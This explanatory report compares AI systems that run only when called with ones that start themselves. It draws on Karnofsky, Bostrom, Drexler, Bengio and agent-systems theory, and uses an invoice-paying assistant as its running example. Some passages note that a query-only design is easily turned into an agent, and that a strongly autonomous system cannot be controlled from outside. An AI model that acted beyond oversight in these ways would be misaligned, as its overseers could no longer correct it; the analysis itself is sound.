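# AI systems that run only when called and AI systems that start themselves

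## What does it mean for an AI system to run only when called?

Some AI systems compute only when a request reaches them. When someone types a question into a chatbot, computers in a data center take a few seconds to produce an answer, and nothing more happens until the next question. Other AI systems start work at a set hour, when an email arrives, when another program sends a request, or at a time they scheduled during earlier work. Some people who write about AI safety use this difference to sort AI into tools, which wait, and agents, which start themselves. The distinction is appealing because a person seems to stay in charge of a machine that does nothing until the person asks.

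How accurate that idea is depends first on which part of an AI assistant is waiting. The model, the part people usually have in mind, behaves quite differently from the software around it.

### What happens in a call

A language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text. Each pass through the procedure produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Ordinary software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the pass until a stop marker appears or the text reaches a length limit. The whole exchange from request to finished response is a *call*. A call may take less than a second, or many minutes if the model writes out long reasoning before its answer.

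A language model does nothing between calls. The numbers that make up the model stay in a computer's memory and a server program waits for the next request, but the model isn't running. It also keeps no record of its previous answers. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the app sends the earlier messages along with each new one.

On its own, a model can only return an output such as text. To do anything else, it needs a *harness*, which is ordinary software that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, such as opening a file or sending a payment, and returns the result to the model in another call. A *run* is one period of this work, from start to stop, and can contain one call or hundreds. Each run is started by a *trigger*, which can be a typed request, a scheduled time, an event or another program.

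The definition of a call doesn't require a person to send it. In a run of fifty calls, a person may have typed one request and the harness composed the other forty-nine. "Runs only when called" and "runs only when a person asks" are therefore different claims, though people arguing about tools tend to confuse them.

### One assistant in four arrangements

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. The harness fetches an unpaid invoice and sends its text to the model, which outputs a request to look up the matching purchase order. The harness finds the order and calls the model again with the details. The amounts match, so the model outputs a request to pay $1,840. The harness instructs the bank, records the payment, and calls the model a third time for a short note to the clerk, which ends the run.

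The firm can arrange for such runs to start in four ways.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks each time | A typed request to pay this invoice | Human-initiated |
| Every morning | A clock reaches 7:00 | Machine-initiated |
| On arrival | An invoice lands in the mailbox | Machine-initiated |
| Own wake-up | A timer that the assistant set in its previous run | Self-initiated |

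In the last arrangement, the model's output at the end of each run also includes a time for the next one. If a supplier offers a discount that expires on Thursday, the output might specify Wednesday afternoon, and the harness sets a timer for then. The Wednesday run is still machine-initiated, since a clock starts it, but the assistant chose the time. "Self-initiated" refers to this special case. The term makes sense only if the "self" is defined, and here it means the model, the harness and the timer together.

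Nobody at the firm requests the individual runs in the three automatic arrangements. The owner gave a single *standing instruction* to pay every invoice that matches an order, and that instruction authorizes all the later runs.

The model is identical in all four arrangements and receives the same kind of text. Unless the harness mentions the trigger in that text, nothing in the model's input distinguishes a run that the clerk started from one that a clock started. The model computes only when the harness calls it, even in the arrangement where the assistant sets its own alarm. In that arrangement, the assistant as a whole "starts itself" because it includes a timer and a few lines of ordinary code.

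### Karnofsky's tools and agents

The best-known distinction between tool AI and agent AI comes from a May 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In it, he explained why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected tool AI, which he considered safer. He gave Google Maps as an example. The program scores many routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another.

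Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions that begin with the same step, calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is and what it would probably lead to, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from what follows it, and so could choose the tool version. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in what he called an "agent mode", but it could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores.

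So Karnofsky distinguishes between showing a result and carrying it out, regardless of when the program runs. If the invoice assistant starts at 7:00 every morning, compares invoices with orders and prints a list of recommended payments without making any, it is a tool by his definition, even though no one asks for the run. It would be an agent if it ran only at the clerk's request but paid the invoice immediately, without displaying anything first.

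Two of his remarks, both in the part of the essay reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, relate a little more closely to initiative. He wrote that a tool would treat its data set as fixed and, where more data would help, could output a proposal to collect more. People might later let it skip their review of some steps, once those steps had proved reliable. He also imagined plugging a tool into a process of self-improvement that would end after a set number of rounds. These are limits on what a system does and for how long, so a clock could start either process without violating them.

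His readers brought in timing almost at once. One commenter on that post gave as examples of existing agents a household cleaning robot and scripts that check on servers and send mail under certain conditions. Another, a system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the essay itself, described a routine progression at work: write something that answers a question, give it the power to act once it answers reliably, then leave it running in the background as a "daemon" so that it needs as little human input as possible. The administrator's progression has two changes in it. Giving the program power to act crosses Karnofsky's line. Leaving it to run unattended is a separate step, though in practice the two often come together, which may be why people treat them as one. (The better-known replies, such as Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, dispute how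 safe a system that only displays its plans would be.)

"Runs only when called" is thus a further criterion, which cannot borrow its support from Karnofsky's argument.

### Where the call-only criterion comes from

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared existing definitions of "agent" and proposed their own. They defined an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, follows its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. Their standard example of a program that is not an agent was a payroll program. Its output does not normally affect its later input, and it does not act over time, because after running once it "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". By the same reasoning, a spell checker that a word processor runs on request is typically not an agent, but one that monitors typing and corrects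 it as the user writes might be.

Franklin and Graesser were separating agents from programs and did not discuss tools, but their payroll program, which waits to be called, is effectively a call-only system. Discussing an IBM definition that required "some degree of independence", they wondered whether a payroll program would qualify if it called itself on a certain day of the month, and left the question open. By their own definition, such a program would presumably still not be an agent, since this month's payroll would not normally change what it reads next month. If so, scheduling its own runs does not make a program an agent, and their definition depends mainly on the feedback between acting and sensing.

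In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then "pauses to await the next command". A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly toward long-range objectives. The genie is the caste he defined by its waiting, though it acts rather than only answering questions. Bostrom listed tools separately, as systems not designed to show goal-directed behavior. A tool can run without prompting, according to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book. Its example is an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular science books, without aiming at any particular outcome.

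Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. His model case is translation, which takes in one text and returns another. He calls such tasks "bounded" and "episodic", meaning they have a limited time horizon, which makes them well suited to a system that runs only when called. But his case for safety depends on those bounds, not on who starts the task. Many of the services he has in mind run inside other services, so the caller is itself software. His list of jobs for advanced AI also includes monitoring deployed systems, which is hard to picture as a single question and answer.

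The closest thing to a call-only rule in the research literature is a design proposed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would take a question and a candidate answer and return the probability that the answer is correct. They describe it as "query-driven". Each query would go to a "fresh instance" with no memory of earlier ones, and the same query would always get the same result. But their account of what an agent is doesn't mention timing. It has three "pillars", each a matter of degree, which are affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Query-driven operation matters to them because a system that starts afresh with every query has no persistent state, which they argue it would need to keep track of a goal and pursue it.

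Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that this would be easy to undo. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, and have other software carry out the answers. Feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query would have a similar effect, and either way each query would still be a call. Today's chat models also run only when called, but they don't share the rest of the Scientist AI's design, because developers typically make them goal-directed in later stages of training, according to the same paper.

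The criterion is stated outright only in a comment thread. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, the reading group's next installment, one participant described a tool as "something that always waits, that defaults to doing nothing", and an agent as something that starts pursuing goals as soon as it boots up. The participant argued that defaulting to doing nothing makes a system safer, as one mitigation among several and not as a proof of safety. Another participant replied that the difference mostly vanishes when someone presses the start button on the tool, and that a program which pauses before each input did not match the tool arguments they had read. The second participant was right about the arguments of Karnofsky and Bostrom, at least. Defining a tool as something that waits may still be a good proposal, but it needs a justification separate from their arguments.

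### Timing, goals, powers and memory

Much of the confusion comes from treating four separate properties as one. When a system runs depends on its trigger. Which outcomes its choices favor depends mainly on its training and instructions. A chess program that computes only on its own turn still favors winning. What a system can do depends on its abilities and on the access people have given it, so the invoice assistant can empty the firm's account only if the harness can reach the bank. A system remembers only if something carries information from one call or run to the next. This may be just a text file that the harness saves and sends back.

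A firm can change how an AI system starts, its goal, its access or its memory and leave the others roughly as they were. Scheduling the invoice assistant to run at 7:00, instead of when the clerk asks, doesn't give it a new goal, new access or a memory. Connecting it to the bank changes what it can do, whether the clerk or the schedule starts it.

The word "reactive" has several meanings. In everyday talk about AI it often means call-only, as the opposite of "proactive". Franklin and Graesser's table of agent properties uses it for a system that responds "in a timely fashion to changes in the environment", and Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings use it in much the same way in their 1995 definitions. In computer science, following David Harel and Amir Pnueli, a reactive system is a program that keeps interacting with its surroundings and is not meant to end, such as the software that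 controls an elevator. The payroll program is reactive only in the everyday sense, because it acts only on request, does not watch for changes, and ends once it has printed the checks. The elevator software is reactive in the other two senses, because it responds quickly and keeps running between requests. "Call-only" is the safer name for a system that computes only in response to a call. "Reactive system" can then keep its computer science meaning, and a system that answers changes promptly can be described as quick to respond.

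## How did agent theory define reactivity, proactiveness and autonomy?

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, set out a "weak notion of agency" that they thought most AI researchers could accept. They defined an agent as a computer system, usually software, with four properties. Autonomy means that the system operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people, in a shared language. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds to changes there "in a timely fashion". Proactiveness means that it shows "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative", as well as responding to its environment.

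A call-only system such as the payroll program tends to do badly on reactivity in this sense. If an employee resigns on the 3rd and nobody calls the program until the 30th, it cannot respond to the resignation for 27 days.

Wooldridge and Jennings allowed the environment to be a user at a screen, so a chatbot that deals only with a user's messages and answers them promptly is reactive in both their sense and the everyday one. If the system also looks after something else, such as a mailbox, it must respond promptly to changes there too to be reactive in their sense.

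### Goals, events and initiative

In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge pointed out that goal-directed behavior is easy to build. Anyone who writes an ordinary procedure knows what must be true before it starts and what should be true when it finishes, and the second condition is in effect the procedure's goal. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, is goal-directed in this sense, although it does nothing until someone runs it.

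A procedure of this kind relies on the assumptions that nothing relevant will change while it runs and that the reason for running it will still hold at the end. If a supplier sends a corrected invoice just after the invoice assistant has fetched the original, a procedure that carries on regardless will pay the wrong amount. An agent in a changing environment therefore has to notice events that affect its goals or assumptions, which is why Wooldridge wanted reactivity. But a system that reacts to everything never stays with a goal long enough to reach it. He compared the two faults to those of managers who press on with a doomed project and managers who keep switching projects, and he regarded balancing goal pursuit with reactivity as an unsolved design problem.

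Reacting is also easy to build, since a list of rules that pair each stimulus with a response is enough. The lecture slides *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013) contrast such rules with proactiveness, which they describe as generating goals and trying to achieve them, recognizing opportunities, and being "not driven solely by events". The word "solely" allows for a proactive system that an event sets off. In an imagined scene at the start of the 1995 paper, for example, an email tells a researcher that a conference has accepted a paper, and the researcher's digital assistant begins comparing travel options without prompting. Although the email triggered this work, it counts as initiative because the email didn't request travel plans and the assistant did more than announce its arrival. Proactiveness in this sense depends more on where a task comes from than on what starts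 the computation.

### Deciding whether to act on a request

Wooldridge also answered programmers who saw nothing new in agents. Much software consists of "objects", which are bundles of data and procedures for working on that data. Once a programmer makes a procedure public, any other object can invoke it, and the caller alone decides whether it runs. An agent, in Wooldridge's account, receives a request and may turn it down. He passed on a slogan for this difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." He also gave a practical reason for it. A team that designs a whole system can assume that its objects serve a common purpose, but when different organizations build the agents, an action that one agent requests may harm the interests of another.

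A program that runs only when called can still be autonomous in the sense that it can refuse requests. It could sit idle until a request arrives and then decline it, without ever starting itself.

Wooldridge also distinguished agents from objects by their threads of control, a contrast closer to the idea of self-starting. Each agent has its own thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside those of the other agents. The standard object model has one thread for the whole system, so an object does nothing until the thread reaches it. Some programmers had already built "active objects", which have their own threads and can do something without another object acting on them. Wooldridge considered these to be essentially agents, though not necessarily ones capable of flexible behavior. Agent theorists therefore had a concept of software that needs no call from other software, but they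 considered this property less important than flexible behavior.

### Transistors and thermostats

Autonomy was the hardest of the properties to define. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining agents by "autonomous rational action". They took autonomy to mean operating without direct intervention or guidance, and rationality to mean doing as well as possible by some measure of performance. They concluded that this criterion was too weak because even a transistor meets it. A transistor switches a current without guidance, and it is easy to invent a measure by which it always does the best thing.

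Some agent theorists defined an agent as a system most conveniently described in terms of beliefs and desires. A light switch, for example, can be described as passing current when it believes we want it to. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham observed that this description is consistent but useless, because we already have a simpler account of how the switch works. On this view, whether something is an agent depends partly on how well the observer understands it, and adding a timer to the switch wouldn't change whether it is one.

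A thermostat is a better test of self-starting than a transistor, since it turns the heating on and off all winter without a request. Researchers disagreed about what to call it, but none of those cited here took its ability to act unasked as a sign of sophistication. Wooldridge's textbook counts it as an agent, though not an intelligent one. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, called it autonomous but not an agent, because it lacks flexibility, which for them included taking the initiative "where appropriate". They said the same of xbiff, a small program that changes an icon when new email arrives. Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an autonomous agent, at the bottom of the range.

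Franklin and Graesser required that an agent not need another entity to supply its input or use its output, which excludes many programs that run only when called. But they did not require an agent to start itself. They wrote that a software agent, "once invoked, typically runs until it decides not to", so a person may start the program as long as it then keeps running.

### Autonomy from whom, and about what?

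The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation, so "autonomous" is incomplete on its own. He distinguished between autonomy from the environment's stimuli and autonomy from other agents. In a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he specified that X is autonomous from Y for a given goal in a given context. The invoice assistant might be autonomous from the clerk about when to pay, but not from the bank, which has to move the money. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) treats dependence as the opposite of autonomy in this sense.

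He also distinguished executive from motivational autonomy. A system with only executive autonomy can choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. One with motivational autonomy has its own goals and adopts other people's only when it has a motive to. In the 2011 lecture he called motivational autonomy the complete form of autonomy, and he did not count systems that merely pair stimuli with responses as real agents. A real agent responds to an event according to how it affects a goal, doing nothing if the goal is already satisfied and acting if it is not.

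Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, built a stricter scheme on the same idea. Everything that can act or be described is an object. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even someone else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds a person's coffee and only an object again when nobody has a use for it. Most goals come from another agent, which may itself have got them from another. This chain has to start somewhere, so Luck and d'Inverno included agents that generate their own goals, and called these autonomous. Autonomous agents generate goals from "motivations", which are standing preferences rather than particular states of affairs. For example, greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce.

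Their example of a potentially autonomous machine is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally sets itself the goal of fitting tires to cars. When its power runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging, and when it nears overheating, it may decide to pause. Ordinary programs are agents in this scheme but not autonomous, because their goals come from programmers.

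Luck and d'Inverno's account is weakest on where motivations come from. An engineer defined the robot's "achievement" as fitting tires, so its goals still seem to trace back to a person. Luck and d'Inverno could reply that the robot produces goals that nobody gave it, but they acknowledged that they had not yet explained how motivations generate goals. Castelfranchi's lecture lists motives built in by a designer as one of several origins of goals. This suggests that having goals of one's own is partly a matter of degree, whereas Luck and d'Inverno had insisted in 1995 that autonomy either exists or does not.

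Luck and d'Inverno later softened this position in *Autonomy*. They kept the strong sense of autonomy, in which an agent generates its own goals, but accepted independence from others as a practical approximation that comes in degrees. They also warned that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in a system that controls tanks or missiles. By definition, nobody can control such a system from outside, so its designers have to rely on the motivations they build into it. Independence is easier to limit. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, describe researchers who measure an agent's autonomy by its share in making a decision, from full control down to none, where the agent is "command driven". A firm could then give the agent more or less of a say as circumstances change, although it is unclear whether the user or the agent should judge when a change is due.

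### When should software act unasked?

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, proposed a rule for deciding when initiative from software is welcome, which definitions of initiative don't cover. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step.) In course slides, Mutlu calls Horvitz's work the foundational framework for proactive systems. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

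The rule compares the expected value of acting with that of waiting. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, and let u stand for the value of an outcome to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two options are equally good when

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Now call the gain from acting when the user wants it B, which is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Call the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it C, which is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The equation becomes p × B = (1 − p) × C, and solving for p gives

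threshold = C / (B + C)

The software should act when p is above the threshold and wait when p is below it. For the invoice assistant, the values might be these:

| | Clerk wants the invoice paid | Clerk does not |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant pays | 1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant waits | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting when the clerk wanted the payment is only a nuisance, because the clerk can still make it by hand. Paying when the clerk did not want it is worse, because the firm has to get its money back. B is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and C is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the threshold is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, where both options have an expected value of 0.64. If the assistant is 70% sure the clerk wants the payment, paying has an expected value of 0.73 and waiting has one of 0.58.

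The threshold depends on the situation. If a late payment would mean losing a discount, the value of waiting when the clerk wants the payment might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the threshold would drop to 0.5. In Horvitz's own example, the threshold rises because an unwanted interruption is worse for a user who is focused on another task, so the software should be surer before it acts.

Asking the clerk is often better than either paying or waiting. Suppose asking is worth 0.9 when the clerk wants the payment and 0.7 when the clerk doesn't. By the same arithmetic, the assistant should wait if the probability that the clerk wants the payment is below about 0.38, ask if it is between 0.38 and about 0.86, and pay without asking if it is higher.

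Horvitz's rule covers acting unasked, but LookOut had to analyze the message unasked to get the probability it needed to apply the rule. A program can also compute unasked without acting unasked. In manual mode, LookOut acted only when the user clicked its icon, but the user could set the icon to show a red check mark whenever LookOut would otherwise have acted, which still required it to analyze mail unasked.

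### The definitions applied to the invoice assistant

The four ways of starting the invoice assistant come out differently under these definitions.

| Test | Clerk asks | Every morning | On arrival | Own wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a new invoice in time | Only if the clerk does | Within a day | Yes | If it picks a good time |
| Takes the initiative | No | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, over timing |
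| Works without direct intervention | After the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senses and acts over time, unfed | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Generates its own goals | No | No | No | No |

The last two arrangements rank in opposite orders on Wooldridge and Jennings's reactivity and proactiveness. An assistant that starts whenever an invoice lands is the most reactive of the four, but it follows a fixed rule that pairs a stimulus with a response. The assistant that sets its own timer may notice a new invoice later, but it shows some initiative when it picks Wednesday to catch a discount that expires on Thursday. So replacing the clerk's request with a mailbox trigger makes the assistant more reactive and hardly more proactive, which is not what people usually mean when they contrast reactive tools with proactive agents.

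Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the morning assistant comes closer to being an agent than a payroll program that starts itself once a month, because the assistant records each payment and so shortens the list of unpaid invoices it reads the next day. Whether an assistant that stops every morning acts "over time" depends on whether the timer counts as part of it. Wooldridge's test of whether a system can refuse requests does not distinguish systems that start themselves from systems that run only when called, because the same model and harness can decline a mismatched invoice however the run began.

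Castelfranchi would say that the self-timing assistant decides when to run independently of the clerk and the owner, and that it has executive autonomy over the steps it takes. It has no motivational autonomy, because paying suppliers is the owner's goal. Luck and d'Inverno would call the assistant an agent in all four arrangements, but would not call it autonomous in any of them.

Horvitz's rule applies to each payment separately. Once the owner has given a standing instruction, the assistant can be nearly certain that someone wants a matching invoice paid, so it should pay, whether a clock, an email or its own timer started the run. If the amounts differ and the probability that someone wants the invoice paid is only 0.5, it should ask the clerk.

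## How do reactive systems differ from programs that finish?

Under Horvitz's rule, each payment is a separate decision, and engineers can judge a lot of software the same way, one input and one output at a time. This was not enough for the team designing the electronics of the Lavi, an Israeli fighter aircraft. The computer scientist David Harel began advising them in the early 1980s. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalled that the radar specialists could give the precise algorithm for measuring the distance to a target. But when he asked what happened if the pilot pressed a certain button, someone had to look it up in a two-volume document. A clause in the other volume might then change the answer if a missile had locked on to a ground target. By the eighth or ninth question, even the customer, the air force, didn't know the answer. The decision could then fall to a low-level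 programmer working on a remote part of the code.

The distance algorithm is a small *transformational system*, a program that takes an input, computes an output and ends. A compiler is a larger one that reads source code, writes machine code and exits. The aircraft's electronics as a whole are a *reactive system*. Harel and Pnueli (1985) gave this name to systems that keep interacting with their surroundings, in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*. An operating system is another example. It responds to keystrokes, starts other programs and shares out memory for as long as the computer is on, without ever producing a final output.

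Harel and Pnueli singled out reactive systems because engineers lacked good ways to describe their behavior. Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990) explained in *STATEMATE*, an account of a design tool they had built, that such a description must cover how inputs and outputs relate over time, as well as which outputs follow from given inputs. For example, an engineer can list the activities of a cash machine, such as identifying the customer and reporting a balance, and note that the account number can pass between them. This doesn't specify when the number passes, how often, or which activity initiates the transfer.

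By this definition, a call to a language model is transformational. An assistant that handles a firm's mail for years is reactive, even if it consists only of such calls and some ordinary code.

### Who sets the pace?

Gérard Berry led the design of Esterel, a programming language for control software. *The Esterel v5 Language Primer* (Berry, 2000) keeps the transformational class but splits the other systems by whether the program or its environment sets the pace. An "interactive" system handles requests when it can and delivers results when they are ready. A "reactive" system has to keep up with its environment, as the controller of an industrial process does. Berry counted operating systems as interactive, whereas Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, counted them as reactive. This report uses the broader sense of "reactive", except where Berry's split matters.

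Large systems usually mix all three kinds. In Berry's example of a bank, the payroll program is transformational, access to the client database is interactive, and the cash machines are reactive. The invoice assistant is mostly interactive, since invoices can sit in the mailbox until the next run. Software that steadies a robot's arm is reactive even in Berry's narrow sense, because it has to keep up with the arm's motion.

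Berry also described reactive systems as "purely input-driven", which is close to the everyday meaning of "reactive". But his examples include aircraft software, so a program that only responds to stimuli can still be in continuous control of something dangerous.

### Judging an unending sequence

A compiler is correct if it finishes and gives the right output for every input. A reactive system has no final output to check, so Manna and Pnueli considered all the infinite sequences of states or events that a program could generate. (If the program stops, they make the sequence infinite by repeating the last state forever.) A property is a set of acceptable sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can generate belongs to the set.

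The computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished the two kinds of property that matter most. A *safety property* holds if something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* holds if something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing may be trivial. For the invoice assistant, "the firm never pays an invoice twice" is a safety property, and "the firm eventually pays every matching invoice" is a liveness property.

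The safety and liveness properties require different evidence. If the firm breaks the safety property, it does so at a definite moment, when the second payment goes out, and nothing later can undo the violation. In Manna and Pnueli's formal version, an infinite sequence satisfies a safety property exactly when all its finite beginnings are acceptable. No finite record can refute the liveness property, because an invoice still unpaid after 90 days might be paid on the 91st. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the firm must pay every matching invoice within 30 days, an auditor can identify a violation on day 31.

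A program can easily satisfy a specification that contains only safety properties without doing anything useful. Manna and Pnueli's example is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes never be in a sensitive stretch of code at the same time. A program that never lets any process into that code meets the requirement. Likewise, an invoice assistant that never pays anyone meets a requirement not to pay anyone twice.

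Manna and Pnueli also distinguished things that must happen at least once, such as paying a particular invoice, from things that must happen repeatedly without end, such as checking the mailbox. A call-only assistant cannot guarantee the second kind of liveness on its own, because something else has to keep calling it. If the clerk who makes the requests leaves and nobody takes over, invoices go unpaid even though the assistant has made no mistake.

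### Which side controls an action?

In *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, Lynch and Tuttle (1988) define an automaton as a set of possible states with rules for moving between them, where each move carries the name of an action. They divide actions into inputs, outputs and internal actions, according to "who determines when the action is performed". The automaton's surroundings control its inputs, which it cannot block. The automaton controls its outputs and internal actions, and its rules can restrict when they occur.

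One example is a candy machine with two buttons. Its state is a single number that starts at 0 and records the last button pushed. At 1, the machine can dispense a Skybar, and at 2, it can dispense either of two other bars. Dispensing any bar resets the number to 0. At 0 it can't dispense anything. The customer is another automaton, and its outputs are the button pushes that the machine receives as inputs. The customer starts in a state where it can already push a button, so it doesn't need an input first.

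Lynch and Tuttle did not write about call-only systems, but their model can be used to define them precisely. A system is call-only if it starts in a state where it can take no action of its own until an input arrives, and if it returns to such a state after each response. The candy machine meets this definition, but the customer does not. A call-only system can also be reactive, as the candy machine is, because it goes on serving customers indefinitely.

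The model also covers connected components. Lynch and Tuttle required that at most one component control any given action, so the customer still controls each push. But when they treated the machine and the customer as one automaton, every action became an output of the whole. This larger automaton had no inputs and ran by itself, even though the machine within it still ran only when called.

The same applies to the invoice assistant that sets its own timer. If the boundary includes only the model and the harness, the alarm is an input from outside. If it also includes the timer, the alarm is one of the system's own actions. So the formal answer to "who starts this action?" is exact once someone has fixed the boundary, but it can change when the boundary moves. The answer also covers only control over timing. Lynch and Tuttle's model describes the states in which the customer can push a button,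 but not why the customer would push it.

Because an automaton cannot block its inputs, its designer must allow for every input that could arrive. Lynch and Tuttle included a greedy customer who keeps pushing a candy machine's buttons without waiting for the candy. They often required an automaton to behave correctly only if its environment does. An accounts department can't rely on that condition, because suppliers sometimes send the same invoice twice.

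### Building a reactive system out of calls

Programmers can turn a transformational program into a reactive system without changing the program. They need a step function, some stored state and a loop. In the notation of Brown University course slides on state machines, the step function has the form

update: States × Inputs → States × Outputs

It takes the current state and a new input, and returns a new state and an output. The designer also chooses an initial state. The loop then does the following:

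1. Wait for an input.
2. Apply the step function to the stored state and the input.
3. Store the new state and send the output.
4. Go back to 1.

*Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2014) describes reactive systems as machines that read inputs, write outputs and update their state at each step. The state keeps only the part of the input history that matters for what comes next. In principle, the output could instead depend directly on the entire history, but LibreTexts' *State Machines* points out that such a rule becomes unwieldy as the history grows.

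Each use of the step function is transformational, so a call-only language model can compute it. The state can be a text file that the harness saves after one call and sends back with the next. If the software picks words at random, the random numbers count as part of the input. Agent loops around language models follow this pattern. Such a system can run for years, without further requests from a person if its inputs come from a clock or if the harness feeds each output back as the next input.

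The stored state lets a system do things it otherwise couldn't. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, takes an input, computes and halts. In *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*, Goldin and Wegner (1998) added a work tape that keeps its contents between interactions, and showed that the resulting machines are more expressive than ordinary Turing machines. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) reports that "amnesic" versions, which lack this persistence, are less expressive than those that have it. The difference is in how the machines behave over a series of requests. A ticket dispenser at a bakery counter gives a different number for each identical push of its button, which it couldn't do based on the current push alone. Recognizing a repeated invoice also requires memory of earlier requests.

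### One invoice, two payments

Suppose invoice 1047, for $1,840, arrives on Monday, and the supplier's software sends it again on Thursday as a reminder. Each time, the harness gives the model the invoice and its purchase order, but no record of past payments. On Monday the amounts match, so the model outputs a request to pay. It receives the same text on Thursday and outputs the same request, so the firm pays a total of $3,680 for one delivery.

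No test that checks each response only against its own input can distinguish deployments that never pay an invoice twice from those that do. Such a test must pass the pair "invoice 1047 with a matching order; pay", because paying the invoice once is correct. If that pair occurs twice, the test passes both occurrences, even though the firm has paid the same invoice twice.

Now suppose the harness keeps a list of paid invoices and uses it at every step. If the incoming invoice is on the list, the assistant declines it. Otherwise, the assistant pays it and adds it to the list.

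| Event | List before | Action | List after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: 1047 arrives | Empty | Pay | 1047 |
| Tuesday: 1052 arrives | 1047 | Pay | 1047, 1052 |
| Thursday: 1047 arrives again | 1047, 1052 | Decline | 1047, 1052 |

An engineer can prove that an assistant with this design never pays an invoice twice, no matter how long it runs, by using what Manna and Pnueli call an invariance principle. The engineer shows that a condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. Here the condition is that the list includes every invoice the firm has paid, and that the firm has paid none of them twice. It holds at the start because the list is empty and the firm has paid nothing. If an arriving invoice is on the list, the assistant pays nothing, so the condition still holds. If the invoice isn't on the list, the firm hasn't paid it before, so the assistant pays it for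 the first time and adds it to the list, which keeps the list complete.

This limits what the duplicate payment shows. Checking individual steps can establish a property of an unending sequence if the check includes the stored state and covers every step the system could take. Testers who sample a model's responses don't check the stored state or cover every step. Nobody can try every text a language model might receive, but the firm can put the list and the comparison in the harness, as a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the bank. The proof then holds whatever the model outputs.

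Whether the list prevents a second payment depends on the rest of the deployment. If the 7:00 run overlaps with one that the clerk started, both may check the list before either has added invoice 1047, and both will pay it. The firm needs mutual exclusion, so that only one run at a time can check, pay and record. A crash after the payment but before the entry in the list also leads to a second payment, because the next run will find no record of the first. Writing the entry first prevents this, but a crash before the payment then leaves an invoice on the list that the firm never paid. That order preserves the safety property but can violate the liveness property. If the supplier sends the reminder under a new number, the list will not prevent a second payment.

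Liveness has to be proved separately. Manna and Pnueli describe proofs that measure the distance to the good event and show that it shrinks until the event happens. If the assistant always pays the oldest matching invoice first, the number of invoices ahead of any given one falls with each payment until its turn comes, as long as runs keep happening and payments go through. If it pays the largest first, and larger invoices keep arriving, a small supplier might wait forever, even though every response would look reasonable.

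High scores on tests of single responses therefore do not show that a deployment will work correctly. Two firms could use the same model, and only the one whose harness kept no list of payments would pay twice. This could happen whether the system or a person started the runs. For example, the clerk could ask for the payment on Monday and a colleague could ask for it again on Thursday.

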